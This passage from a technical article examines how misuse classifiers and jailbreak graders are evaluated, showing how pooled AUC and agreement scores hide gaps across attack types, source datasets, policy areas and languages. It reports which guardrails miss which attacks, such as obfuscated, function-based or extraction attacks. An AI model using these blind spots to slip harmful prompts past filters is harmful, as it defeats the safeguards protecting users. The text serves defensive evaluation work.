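For a test between this case and a balanced one, a tester can calculate the highest AUC that a classifier could reach from the source alone. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) derives this maximum for a program that sees only which group an item belongs to. The best such program ranks the groups by their share of positive items, and its AUC is 1 exactly when no group contains both labels. For the everyday and attack datasets, the maximum is the 0.90 calculated above. The calculation uses only the counts of harmful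 and harmless items in each dataset, so a tester can do it before running any classifier. A pooled AUC below the maximum does not prove that the classifier detects harm, because the classifier could have reached it by recognising the source. In Fomin's benchmark of jailbreaks and other prompts, 11 of the 17 datasets have a single label, so the maximum is likely to be high.

### The mammography study

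Tsue and colleagues found that a model for detecting breast cancer in mammograms had a higher AUC on a pooled dataset than on either of its two parts. They trained a neural network on exams from Washington University in St. Louis and from OPTIMAM, a database of exams from the UK's National Health Service. The US data had 120,112 exams with 3,467 cancers, and the UK data had 16,693 exams with 5,655 cancers.

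They then tested it on screening exams from women whose images were not in the training data. Cancer was present in 102 of the 11,593 US exams (0.9%), a natural rate for screening. The UK exams were deliberately selected to include extra cancers, and cancer was present in 590 of 1,880 (31.4%). The model's AUC was 0.838 on the US exams, 0.892 on the UK exams and 0.945 on both together.

By these counts, 77% of the pairs pair a UK cancer with a healthy US exam. Sorting the exams by country alone would give an AUC of 0.876, which is higher than the model's AUC within the US.

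Several checks showed that the model was using the exam's country. It gave UK exams higher scores on average, whether or not they showed cancer. Tsue and colleagues also trained a second network to guess the dataset from the image, and it reached an AUC of 0.954, so the images clearly reveal their origin. Finally, the AUC for UK cancers against healthy US exams was 0.367 higher than the AUC for US cancers against healthy UK exams (about 0.98 versus 0.61, calculated from the published figures).

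#### What rebalancing changed

To remove the shortcut, Tsue and colleagues retrained the model with cancers sampled equally from both countries and healthy exams sampled the same way. The gap between the two cross-country AUCs shrank from 0.367 to 0.092. Diagnostic exams, which doctors order after a suspicious finding, had caused a similar problem within the US data, where 10.2% of them showed cancer. The retrained model had an AUC of 0.861 on US screening exams, 0.862 on US diagnostic exams and 0.903 on the two combined. They then trained a third model that kept the balanced sampling but left out diagnostic exams.

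| Model | US AUC | UK AUC | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 |
| Balanced by country | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 |
| Balanced, screening exams only | 0.882 | 0.919 | 0.905 |

Each change raised the AUC in both countries but lowered the pooled AUC. A hospital that chose by the pooled score would pick the model that ranked worst in each country. All three models ran on the same exams, so using a shared test set doesn't prevent reversals in AUC, although it does prevent them in detection rates. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) explains that a model can be better within every group and still do worse on the cross-group pairs.

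The US improvement is uncertain because the test had only 102 US cancers. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.792 to 0.878 for the original model and from 0.844 to 0.912 for the third. The pooled difference is misleading, but it looks statistically secure because its intervals, 0.936 to 0.954 and 0.893 to 0.917, don't overlap.

However, the third model's AUC on US diagnostic exams was 0.809, down from 0.862, because it had never trained on such exams.

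#### The simulation

Tsue and colleagues simulated two datasets to find out when pooling inflates AUC. Both had the same AUC and bell-shaped score distributions. In the first, 20% of the items were positive. In the second, they varied the positive share from 10% to 99% and raised all the scores by 0 to 4 standard deviations.

The two datasets had the same AUC when scored separately. The pooled AUC rose above that value when the second dataset had higher scores and a sufficiently higher share of positives, and fell below it when the second dataset had higher scores but a lower share of positives. The pooled AUC matched the separate AUCs at every share of positives only when there was no shift in scores between the datasets.

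Their formula for the difference has one term for each cross-dataset pairing. In the example of everyday and attack datasets, the favourable pairs have an AUC 0.35 above the within-dataset value and the unfavourable pairs have one 0.47 below it, so

pooled AUC − 0.60 = 0.81 × 0.35 − 0.01 × 0.47 = +0.279

A shift of about two standard deviations is enough to produce these values.

A model can rely on a shortcut even when its pooled AUC falls between the AUCs on its parts. The third mammography model had an AUC of 0.925 on US exams from one type of scanner, 0.860 on those from another and 0.882 on both together. It still tended to give higher scores to exams from the second type of scanner, where cancer was more common.

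#### Evidence that the difference in rates is a cause

The mammography comparison does not show whether the difference in cancer rates created the shortcut or merely accompanied it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested this directly with chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They built training sets with the same number of patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources.

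A model trained on X-rays from two sources, with pneumonia roughly ten times as common at one as at the other, did better on new X-rays from those sources than a model trained on equal rates. The improvement did not carry over to X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, because the difference in rates had led the model to learn something specific to the first two.

The full data showed the same pattern as the mammograms. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. A model trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled X-rays, but 0.805 and 0.733 on the X-rays from each source separately. Sorting the X-rays by source alone gave a pooled AUC of 0.861.

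### When pooling lowers AUC

Pooling can also make a classifier look worse than it is. If the everyday and attack datasets were each half harmful, every pairing would supply a quarter of the pairs, and the pooled AUC would be

0.25 × (0.60 + 0.60 + 0.95 + 0.13) = 0.57

That is below the 0.60 in each dataset. If the dataset with higher scores had 10% harmful items and the other had 90%, the pooled AUC would be 0.22, far worse than guessing, even though the classifier's ranking within each dataset would not change.

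Equalising the share of harmful items across sources therefore removes the inflation but can make the pooled AUC too low. Tsue and colleagues suggest this remedy when the shift in scores is below about 0.4 standard deviations. With a larger shift, only separate results show how well the classifier ranks items within each source.

Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, use an invented medical test to show that pooling can make a test look better or worse. The test is equally good at two centres but tends to give higher results at the second. If 36% of people at the first centre and 83% at the second have the disease, the test looks better on the pooled data than at either centre. If half the people at each centre have the disease, it looks worse.

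#### The covariate-adjusted ROC curve

The AUC is the area under a test's ROC curve. *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) proposes a version of this curve that avoids cross-group comparisons by comparing each person with the disease only with healthy people who share the same value of a covariate. A covariate is any recorded property that might affect the result, such as a patient's age, the hospital or, for a misuse classifier, the group that a prompt belongs to.

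To build the curve for a misuse classifier, a tester would first choose a false-positive rate, such as 5%. In each group, the tester would find the threshold at which the classifier flags 5% of the harmless items, then apply it to that group's harmful items. The height of the curve at 5% is the share of all harmful items flagged this way. Repeating these steps for other false-positive rates gives the rest of the curve.

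The area under this curve is the average of the group AUCs, weighted by each group's share of the harmful items. It is 0.60 for the everyday and attack datasets, whatever their mix. For the three mammography models, the published figures give 0.884, 0.910 and 0.914, so the adjusted score ranks them in the same order as the separate results.

Janes and Pepe use the PSA blood test for prostate cancer as an example. PSA levels and cancer risk both rise with age, so the ordinary ROC curve partly reflects how well the test separates older men from younger ones. To measure the test's performance apart from age, they analysed blood samples from 429 men who later developed prostate cancer and 1,287 men of similar ages who did not. With thresholds that gave a 5% false-positive rate at every age, the test detected 27% of the men who later developed cancer.

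Janes and colleagues consider such a detection rate more useful than the adjusted AUC, because doctors don't have to decide which of two patients is sick. Operators of misuse classifiers don't have to decide which of two prompts is harmful either.

The adjustment makes no difference if harmless items have the same score distribution in every group, because a single threshold then gives every group the same false-positive rate. *A new test for assessing the covariate effect in ROC curves* (Fanjul-Hevia, Pardo-Fernández and González-Manteiga, 2024) provides a statistical test of whether the pooled and adjusted curves differ. Both curves can hide a small group's failure even when they agree.

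### Comparing one group with the rest

Dropping the cross-group pairs also removes information that an operator needs. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* recommends averaging the separate AUCs when people use the rankings only within each task, and using the pooled AUC when one score ranks items across all tasks. A misuse classifier that applies one threshold to all traffic is an example of the second case. If it gives harmless Thai prompts higher scores than harmful English ones, no single threshold will work for both languages, however well the classifier ranks prompts within each.

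Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, report the pairings separately. They worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit, on classifiers that detect toxic comments, and wanted to know whether these treated comments about particular identities differently. For each identity group they calculate three AUCs:

- subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments within the group;
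- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from the rest of the data with harmless comments from the group, and a low value warns of false positives in the group;
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments from the rest of the data with toxic comments from the group, and a low value warns of misses in the group.

An early version of Jigsaw's classifier scored 77,000 short comments built from templates, half of them toxic. For comments containing the word "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98 and the BNSP AUC was 1.0, but the BPSN AUC was 0.43. The classifier separated toxic from harmless comments almost perfectly when both contained the word, but it scored so many of the harmless ones above toxic comments without the word that the ranking was worse than chance. Jigsaw trained a later version to reduce this bias, and its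 BPSN AUC was 0.91.

#### Why pinned AUC failed

Jigsaw's researchers had previously used one number for each group, called pinned AUC. They combined the group's comments with an equally large random sample of all comments and calculated the AUC of the mixture. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), by the same team, shows that pinned AUC depends on how many of the group's comments are toxic.

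The researchers removed a random half of the harmless comments containing the word "gay" and repeated this 100 times. The early classifier's pinned AUC rose from 0.87 to an average of 0.91, which made it look less biased even though the classifier had not changed. The cause is again the weights. When toxic and harmless comments are equal in number, each of the four pairings makes up a quarter of the pairs. After the removal, pairs of the group's harmless comments with other toxic comments make up only about 17%. The classifier did badly on this pairing, with a BPSN AUC of 0.57 for the word.

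The three separate AUCs avoid this problem because each one specifies whether the positives, the negatives, or both come from the group. The mix still has some effect, because "the rest of the data" is itself a mixture. But a complete table pairing each dataset's positives with each dataset's negatives would have up to 289 AUCs for 17 datasets, compared with 51 for three per dataset.

### One threshold or several

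A classifier can have high cross-group AUCs and still treat groups unequally at a particular threshold. For the word "bisexual", all three AUCs in the early toxicity classifier were at least 0.97. But by another of Borkan and colleagues' measures, a harmless comment with this word scored higher than a harmless comment from the rest of the data about 85% of the time. A threshold set low enough to catch mildly toxic comments could therefore produce a much higher false positive rate for comments with this word.

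The everyday and attack datasets show how large the difference can be. This example assumes that scores are bell-shaped and about two standard deviations higher in the attack dataset, and that the threshold is set so the classifier flags 5% of harmless everyday items.

| | Everyday | Attack | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold: detection rate | 10% | 75% | 69% |
| One threshold: false-positive rate | 5% | 63% | 11% |
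| Separate thresholds: detection rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Separate thresholds: false-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With one threshold, the classifier misses 90% of the harmful everyday items and flags 63% of the harmless items in the attack dataset, but the pooled rates make it look mediocre but usable. A tester who tunes a threshold for each dataset would find a false-positive rate of 5% in both. The tester would see that the classifier barely distinguishes harmful from harmless items, but would miss the high false-positive rate that a single threshold produces on the attack dataset.

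Choosing a separate threshold for each dataset hides more of a classifier's failures when it ranks items well within each dataset. The subgroup AUC for comments containing "homosexual" was 0.98, so a threshold chosen only for those comments would have worked well in a test. But a website using one threshold for all comments would have had to accept either many false positives for that group or many missed toxic comments elsewhere.

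Zech and colleagues chose a threshold for their pneumonia models on each test set so that the models detected 95% of cases. This makes the models comparable for screening, but it doesn't show how many cases a threshold chosen at one hospital would detect at another. A new hospital could match the 95% only after labelling enough of its own X-rays to find the right threshold. Alfano and colleagues' test of cyber misuse probes was closer to real use in this respect, because they set thresholds on separate validation data.

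Separate thresholds are reasonable if the operator can tell which group a prompt belongs to when it arrives. A service could detect a prompt's language and apply a threshold for it, much as Janes and Pepe propose different PSA thresholds for different ages. In their *ROCnReg* software paper, Rodríguez-Álvarez and Inácio (2020) point out that thresholds chosen to equalise false-positive rates can still leave detection rates unequal. The operator also can't choose a threshold by source dataset, because real prompts don't come from one. Nor can the operator reliably choose one by attack type, because misusers have good reason to disguise it.

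## Measured gaps between attack types, datasets and languages

Misuse classifiers that look adequate on a mixed benchmark often miss most harmful prompts in at least one group. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 found gaps of more than 50 percentage points between source datasets, between attack types and between policy areas. Some of the lowest scores are from tools built for a different task, and others may be due to disputed labels.

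### Testing on a dataset the classifier has never seen

In Fomin's benchmark of 18 datasets, the probe's accuracy depended heavily on the source of the prompts. Its AUC fell only from 0.996 on familiar datasets to 0.912 on unseen ones, but at a threshold of 0.5, its accuracy on the left-out dataset ranged from 42.8% (HarmBench) to 99.6% (Dolly).

Both missed attacks and false alarms varied between datasets. The probe detected 42.8% of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests and 98.9% of InjecAgent's 1,054 harmful instructions, which are planted in the output of software tools. It wrongly flagged almost nothing in Dolly but 17.4% of 10,000 office e-mails from Enron. The macro-average accuracy, which gives each dataset equal weight, was 80.6%, close to the pooled 81.8%, so it would not have revealed the spread either.

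Six datasets come with an official test set, which allows a direct comparison between familiar and unfamiliar sources.

| Dataset | Size of official test set | Accuracy when training included the dataset | Accuracy when training left it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 10,000 | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 27,728 | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 5,000 | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 4,000 | 99.2% | 82.6% |
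| Deepset | 116 | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 2,060 | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The drops range from 1.2 to 25.4 points. They are approximate, because the two columns use different samples from each dataset.

Fomin argues that the average understates the problem because it includes easy harmless datasets such as Dolly and OpenOrca. The probe classifies nearly all of these prompts correctly whether or not it has trained on the datasets, so they add thousands of prompts with almost no drop in accuracy. The best threshold also varied, from 0.01 on two datasets to 0.73 on another, so some of the lost accuracy comes from a badly placed threshold, which does not affect AUC.

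A dataset that is hard for one classifier can be easy for another. Fomin built similar probes on three other language models. All had an AUC above 0.99 on familiar sources and between 0.829 and 0.920 on unfamiliar ones, but they did poorly on different datasets. The probe built on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of InjecAgent, and the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none of it.

#### What the probe learned

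One explanation is that the probe partly learned to recognise datasets. The program Fomin trained to identify a prompt's source was even more accurate, at 96.6%, when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many simpler components. Guessing would have been right 5.6% of the time.

This shows only that the information is available, so Fomin also looked for signs that a classifier uses it. Of the 50 most influential features in a classifier built from these components, 14 depended on a single dataset, losing at least half their weight or changing sign when Fomin removed it from training.

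Fomin then deleted from the activations the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. Average accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The changes on individual datasets were again much larger than the average. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of e-mail attacks, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Average accuracy should have improved if the directions had carried only information about the source, so Fomin concludes that the signals for source and harm partly overlap. Fomin does not claim that the 14 features cause the drop on new datasets, since removing them changed the average AUC by only 0.001.

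### Classifiers with opposite blind spots

Fomin also ran two Meta classifiers, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, on the same prompts. The table gives detection rates by attack type, with approximate group sizes calculated from the dataset sizes. The probe's threshold is 0.5.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard | Fomin's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 920 | 36.7% | 97.4% | 69.7% |
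| Jailbreaks | 3,000 | 48.5% | 28.9% | 71.2% |
| Instructions planted in text | 24,300 | 37.3% | 27.4% | 66.7% |
| Instructions planted in tool output | 1,050 | – | – | 99.2% |
| Extraction attacks | 10,100 | 100.0% | 15.2% | 79.2% |
| Datasets of mixed attacks | 9,700 | 54.5% | 38.8% | 83.3% |
| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 40,900 | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.8% |

PromptGuard 2 catches every extraction attack and misses most direct requests, while LlamaGuard does the reverse. Across the five groups that both could process, PromptGuard 2's pooled detection rate is about 55% and LlamaGuard's is about 29%. Direct requests, LlamaGuard's best group, make up only 2% of these harmful prompts, so they have almost no effect on its pooled rate. On a test containing only direct requests and extraction attacks, LlamaGuard would have the higher pooled rate if direct requests made up more than 58% of the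 prompts.

The classifiers' different purposes explain much of this. PromptGuard 2 looks for attempts to manipulate a model, and LlamaGuard looks for dangerous content. The extraction attacks try to obtain a password that the model has been told to keep secret, and a request for a password isn't dangerous content. LlamaGuard's 15.2% on extraction is therefore a reason to use another tool for those attacks, but it isn't evidence that LlamaGuard is bad at detecting dangerous content. Its 28.9% on jailbreaks is better evidence of that, because many jailbreaks contain the kind of request it is meant to recognise. Neither classifier can read the format of tool output, so Fomin left those cells empty.

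The probe appears to be the best all-round choice, but it also raises the most false alarms, so Fomin repeated the comparison with the probe's threshold adjusted to match each rival's false-positive rate. At LlamaGuard's rate of 3.0%, the probe still detected more jailbreaks, instructions planted in text and extraction attacks than LlamaGuard did. At PromptGuard 2's rate of 0.4%, it detected 20.4% of jailbreaks, 20.5% of planted instructions and 11.5% of extraction attacks, well below PromptGuard 2 on all three. Fomin works at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, which is a reason to give these matched results more weight than the comparison at the default threshold.

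Fomin states other limits of the study. It measures how well a classifier works on new sources, but not against attackers who adapt to it. The probe needs access to a model's activations, which customers of closed models don't have. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried closed the gap. The results also depend on which datasets are in the collection, and leaving out one dataset is an easier test if a similar one remains. When Fomin left out both datasets of direct harmful requests together, detection of such requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

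The probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, a gap hidden by the category's overall detection rate of 69.7%. HarmBench includes requests that depend on context, which may be harder to judge. Taking the activations from a different token raised detection on HarmBench to 65.0% but cut it on LLMail from 71.4% to 29.1%.

### Attack types and harm areas in independent tests

Developers at CeSIA, who had no product in the comparison, found the same kind of imbalance with their BELLS benchmark. They wrote or collected 990 plainly worded prompts, a third of them harmful, and produced more than 5,000 jailbreak variants. They ran the tests in January and February 2025, so the results apply to older products.

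According to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, one product, LLM Guard, detected 79.9% of harmful jailbreaks but only 0.2% of direct harmful requests. (The paper's main table swaps these two column headings, as its breakdown by harm area shows.) LLM Guard's BELLS score was still 0.70 because half of the score depends on not flagging plain harmless prompts, so a program that flagged nothing would score 0.50. The 79.9% also hides a failure: LLM Guard's detection rate dropped to zero on some basic syntactic transformations, one of the three families of jailbreak in the test.

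BELLS also shows how detection of direct requests varies across 11 harm areas, with about 30 harmful prompts in each. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

| System | CBRN | Malware and hacking | Disinformation | Expert advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lakera Guard | 63.3% | 90.0% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
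| GPT-4 | 100% | 96.7% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 90.0% | 70.0% | 3.3% |

GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3 are general language models that the researchers asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. Both caught every CBRN request but did worse than the specialised Lakera Guard and Llama Guard 4 on requests for expert advice. Models this capable probably understood the requests for advice but judged them benign. Two human reviewers had to agree on every harmful label, but a classifier's developer might not consider all the same requests harmful.

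BELLS also grades prompts as benign, borderline or harmful. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged few benign prompts and many harmful ones. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard distinguished poorly between the three levels, especially when prompts were in jailbreak form. Their high jailbreak detection rates are therefore partly a response to the form of the prompts rather than their harmful content.

LLM Guard and Prompt Guard specialise in jailbreaks and prompt injections, so they were unlikely to do well on direct requests. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* defends the comparison by arguing that a deployed misuse filter has to handle a wide range of threats. That is a fair reason to warn operators against relying on one of these tools alone, but a weaker reason to rank them below general classifiers. A successor, *BELLS-O* (2026), covers 33 systems, 11 harm categories and 13 attack techniques.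 It tests content moderation, jailbreak detection and prompt-injection detection separately.

#### The same harmful prompts under different attacks

Differences between attack datasets can come from the prompts' topics as well as the attacks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, kept the topics constant by applying each attack to the same 417 harmful prompts. They paired every prompt with a harmless one on the same topic and tested six filters, using each filter's own decision to flag or pass.

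The table shows detection rates for five of the filters against attacks on the model Qwen2.5-7B. A range means the family includes more than one attack. The last column gives false positives on the harmless prompts with no attack applied.

| Filter | Optimisation-based | LLM-assisted | Obfuscation-based | Function-based | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 50–100% | 61–71% | 61–86% | 4% | 5% |
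| LlamaGuard | 71–100% | 77–92% | 63–99% | 43% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 42–100% | 26–28% | 30–78% | 100% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 99–100% | 98–100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 99–100% | 98% | 98–99% | 99% | 14% |

The OpenAI filter detected 77% of harmful prompts sent without an attack, but at most 10% of function-based attacks against any of the seven target models. GradSafe's detection rate fell from 97% to zero. These misses are less harmful than they seem, because only 44% of the function-based attacks drew a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B.

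Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. PromptGuard's results don't support that conclusion, because the version they tested, which is older than the one Fomin tested, also flagged every harmless prompt. The results for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 do support it, although o3 also flagged 14% of harmless prompts. Some of those false positives are debatable, as one of the prompts labelled harmless is a request for instructions for remotely accessing a cash machine.

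### Gaps between policy areas

A company may need a classifier to enforce rules that have little to do with violence or weapons. *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark first released as POLY-GUARD, draws on more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents in eight areas, including finance, law and social media. A language model wrote examples that broke each rule, then rewrote them as similar examples that complied. This produced more than 100,000 items in over 400 risk categories, an average of roughly 250 per category.

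Nineteen guardrails were tested at their own settings. The table gives detection rates for five of them in some of the areas. GDPR is the European Union's data protection law.

| Guardrail | Online communities | GDPR | Finance | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 86.7% | 87.8% | 86.0% | 54.6% | 90.0% |
| WildGuard | 88.3% | 90.2% | 77.1% | 50.3% | 86.2% |
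| LlamaGuard 4 | 60.3% | 3.4% | 60.6% | 29.0% | 75.9% |
| LlamaGuard 3 (1B) | 45.0% | 52.9% | 44.6% | 52.0% | 53.3% |
| Azure Content Safety | 10.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

LlamaGuard 4 detected 75.9% of cybersecurity violations and 3.4% of GDPR violations. As with extraction attacks, a low score may reflect a tool's scope. A general content filter need not count every breach of data protection law or financial rules as harmful, and Microsoft's Azure filter flagged almost none of these breaches.

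LlamaGuard 3 (1B) has the most even results in the table, but they are no better than guessing. Half the items in GuardSet-X are safe, and the published scores imply that only 48–50% of the items this model flagged were unsafe, so it flagged safe and unsafe items about equally often. Its average F1 was still higher than that of the larger LlamaGuard 3 (8B), 0.485 to 0.423, even though about 80% of the social media messages the larger model flagged were unsafe. A classifier that flags at random gets a similar F1 in every group, so small differences between groups are reassuring only if the scores are also good.

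Average scores also hid a decline between versions. On Meta's rules for Instagram, average F1 across 23 categories rose from 0.294 for the first LlamaGuard to 0.605 for the fourth, but F1 on hate speech fell from 0.777 for the third version to 0.734 for the fourth. Kang and colleagues recommend that developers report common and emerging risks separately.

Adding attacks changed the ranking. Granite Guardian (5B) had a higher F1 than WildGuard in seven of the twelve areas and sub-areas. Kang and colleagues then attacked the guardrails with altered versions of unsafe items that the five strongest had all caught. Granite Guardian (5B) missed 92.8% of the altered versions on average, while WildGuard missed 19.8%. Some of the researchers work at Virtue AI, an AI security company, but none of the 19 guardrails is its product.

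### Gaps between languages

Guardrails usually do worse outside English, though the size of the gap depends on what else changes with the language. *SEALGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard 8B detected 58.8% of unsafe prompts in English and 49.6% in Southeast Asian languages. The second figure pools several languages, so detection in one of them could be much lower.

A lower detection rate in one language can mean that the classifier understands the language poorly or that it gives everything in that language lower scores. The false-positive rate helps separate the two explanations, because lower scores for everything would also reduce false positives. A high false-positive rate can mean that the classifier gives everything in the language higher scores, or that the labels are doubtful. In HiveTrace's comparison, for example, most guardrails flagged Russian responses that were labeled harmless.

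Many multilingual results don't show which kinds of error a classifier makes in each language. *CREST* (2025), which presents a guardrail for many languages, merges all the languages in each of several benchmarks and reports one F1 score per benchmark. It also gives separate F1 scores for some widely spoken languages, but F1 doesn't show whether a low score came from missed harmful content or false alarms.

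Benchmark designers also have to choose between translating the same prompts and writing new ones. Translation keeps the subject constant, but it can lose local expressions and meanings. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote new prompts from local AI regulations in 13 language settings, with 20,000 test items. These prompts are closer to what a local operator needs, but a low score in Turkish or Korean could come from the language, the local rules or the difficulty of the prompts.

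Labels limit what such a benchmark can measure. In BabelSafe, five language models judged every item, and Zhao and colleagues kept only the items on which at least four agreed. They then asked ten people to judge each of 80 items per language. The people agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average, so a gap of a few points between languages could easily come from the labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another multilingual guardrail, reports that one benchmark systematically labels harmless content as harmful, which makes the guardrail appear to miss more harmful content than it does. Correcting labels is reasonable, but a developer who corrects them after seeing its own product's errors may also raise the product's score unfairly.

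*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) criticises comparisons that mix the effects of prompt, model and language. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty separately from each test-taker's ability. The method can identify prompts that cause problems only in a particular language, which that language's average score would hide.

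### Where the gaps are small

Some classifiers perform fairly evenly across categories of harm. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a guardrail called LR-Guard on the WildGuardMix dataset and tested it on other prompts from the same dataset. F1 in the 14 categories of unsafe content ranged from 84.85% to 100%. The lowest score was for social stereotypes and discrimination, where people often disagree about what is harmful.

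These scores make the gaps look smaller than they are. If each category contains only harmful prompts, as the names suggest, there can be no false positives and F1 is always at least as high as the detection rate d:

F1 = 2d / (1 + d)

An F1 of 84.85% then corresponds to a detection rate of 73.7%, so the range in detection rates is about 26 points instead of 15. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts in each category. Several categories may be small, since a single miss in 40 prompts would produce an F1 of 98.73%.

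The gaps were larger between datasets. The results below are for the same version of LR-Guard, trained on WildGuardMix.

| Test dataset | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 86.6% | 6.1% | 89.1% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 94.1% | 40.1% | 82.4% |
| ToxicChat | 90.6% | 5.3% | 69.6% |

On ToxicChat, LR-Guard detected more of the harmful prompts than on WildGuardMix and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones, but its F1 was almost 20 points lower because harmful prompts are rarer in ToxicChat, which lowers precision. LR-Guard's real failure was on AEGIS 2.0, where it flagged 40.1% of harmless prompts, but F1 makes ToxicChat look like the problem.

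That failure may be partly due to differing definitions. When Islam and colleagues trained LR-Guard on AEGIS 2.0 instead, its false-positive rate on that dataset fell to 16.5%, but its rate on WildGuardMix rose from 6.1% to 17.9%. Each version had a lower false-positive rate on the dataset whose labels it was trained on. An operator choosing between them would need to know which dataset's labels are closer to its own policy.

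### When a few prompts cause most of the failures

A category can itself pool easy and hard prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) studied this in language models rather than classifiers. It gave four models about 225 prompts three times each, using five prompts from each risk category in an existing benchmark. The temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was zero.

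The models failed in 14.4% of the answers, but 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model had no failures in three attempts. In the remaining 18.3%, the average failure rate was therefore about 79%. If every combination had shared the same 14.4% chance of failure, only about 63% would have had no failures. The failures were concentrated in a few prompts that failed nearly every time. Failures included incoherent answers as well as harmful ones, and the grader that identified them can be wrong.

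With five prompts per category, a 20% failure rate could mean that one prompt always fails or that each prompt fails a fifth of the time. These call for different responses. In the first case, a developer could study the failing prompt and look for others like it. In the second, a misuser could succeed with any of the prompts by asking enough times.

Three attempts are too few to distinguish rare failures from none, so Broadwater repeated each prompt 100 times at temperature zero and fewer times at higher temperatures. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate took 20 to 50 attempts to settle. Models with similar category scores in the short test differed by up to a factor of two in the long test.

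Most classifiers give the same verdict each time they see the same prompt, so repeating a prompt reveals little, and testing near-copies has a similar problem. The jailbreaks in BELLS are variants of fewer than 1,000 original prompts, and Xin and colleagues used the same 417 for every attack. In Fomin's benchmark, all 10,114 extraction attacks target the same hidden password under the same instructions. Although PromptGuard 2's perfect score on them is strong evidence about that one situation, it is weak evidence about extraction attacks in general.

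## When the grader itself fails on one kind of response

An attack success rate depends on a grader, the person or program that decides whether each response gave harmful help. Human grading is slow and expensive, so most researchers use a language model or a trained classifier. Some of these graders count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, while others require specific, usable information. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) lists grader biases that depend on the model and the attack, and a lack of manual checking, among the field's common problems.

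### What one agreement figure leaves out

Developers usually validate a grader by measuring how often it agrees with human labels. This agreement rate is an accuracy, so it has the weaknesses of any pooled score. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six widely used graders on the same human-labelled responses. One dataset had 330 responses, none of them outright refusals, and 73 counted as successful jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench grader agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the responses, but its precision was only 64.7%. These scores imply that it labelled 85 responses as successful jailbreaks and was wrong about 30 of them. A grader that labelled every response a failed jailbreak would have agreed with the human labels 77.9% of the time.

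Agreement between two graders can be just as misleading. *MUSE* (2026), a paper on a safety-testing platform, compares GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 as graders of 190 responses. They agreed on 83.7%, but GPT-4o labelled 12.1% as compliance and GPT-5.2 only 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements about compliance, GPT-4o chose that label and GPT-5.2 did not, so a larger sample would not have cancelled them out.

### A grader that never used the "comply" label

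*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) studied an extreme case using four sets of responses, A to D. Each set contains 900 responses to 100 harmful requests, with each request combined with nine published attack families. Sets A and B use the same prompts on two models, set C uses new requests, and set D uses a third model. Eight main graders from five organisations labelled sets A and B, and six of them also labelled C and D.

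All the graders received the same instructions and assigned one of four labels: refuse, evasive (neither a refusal nor harmful information), comply or gibberish. Bin Safi used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reference grader and took the majority vote over three attempts. The table shows the results for set B, excluding eight gibberish labels.

| Grader | Refuse | Evasive | Comply | Agreement with reference |
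|---|---|---|---|---|
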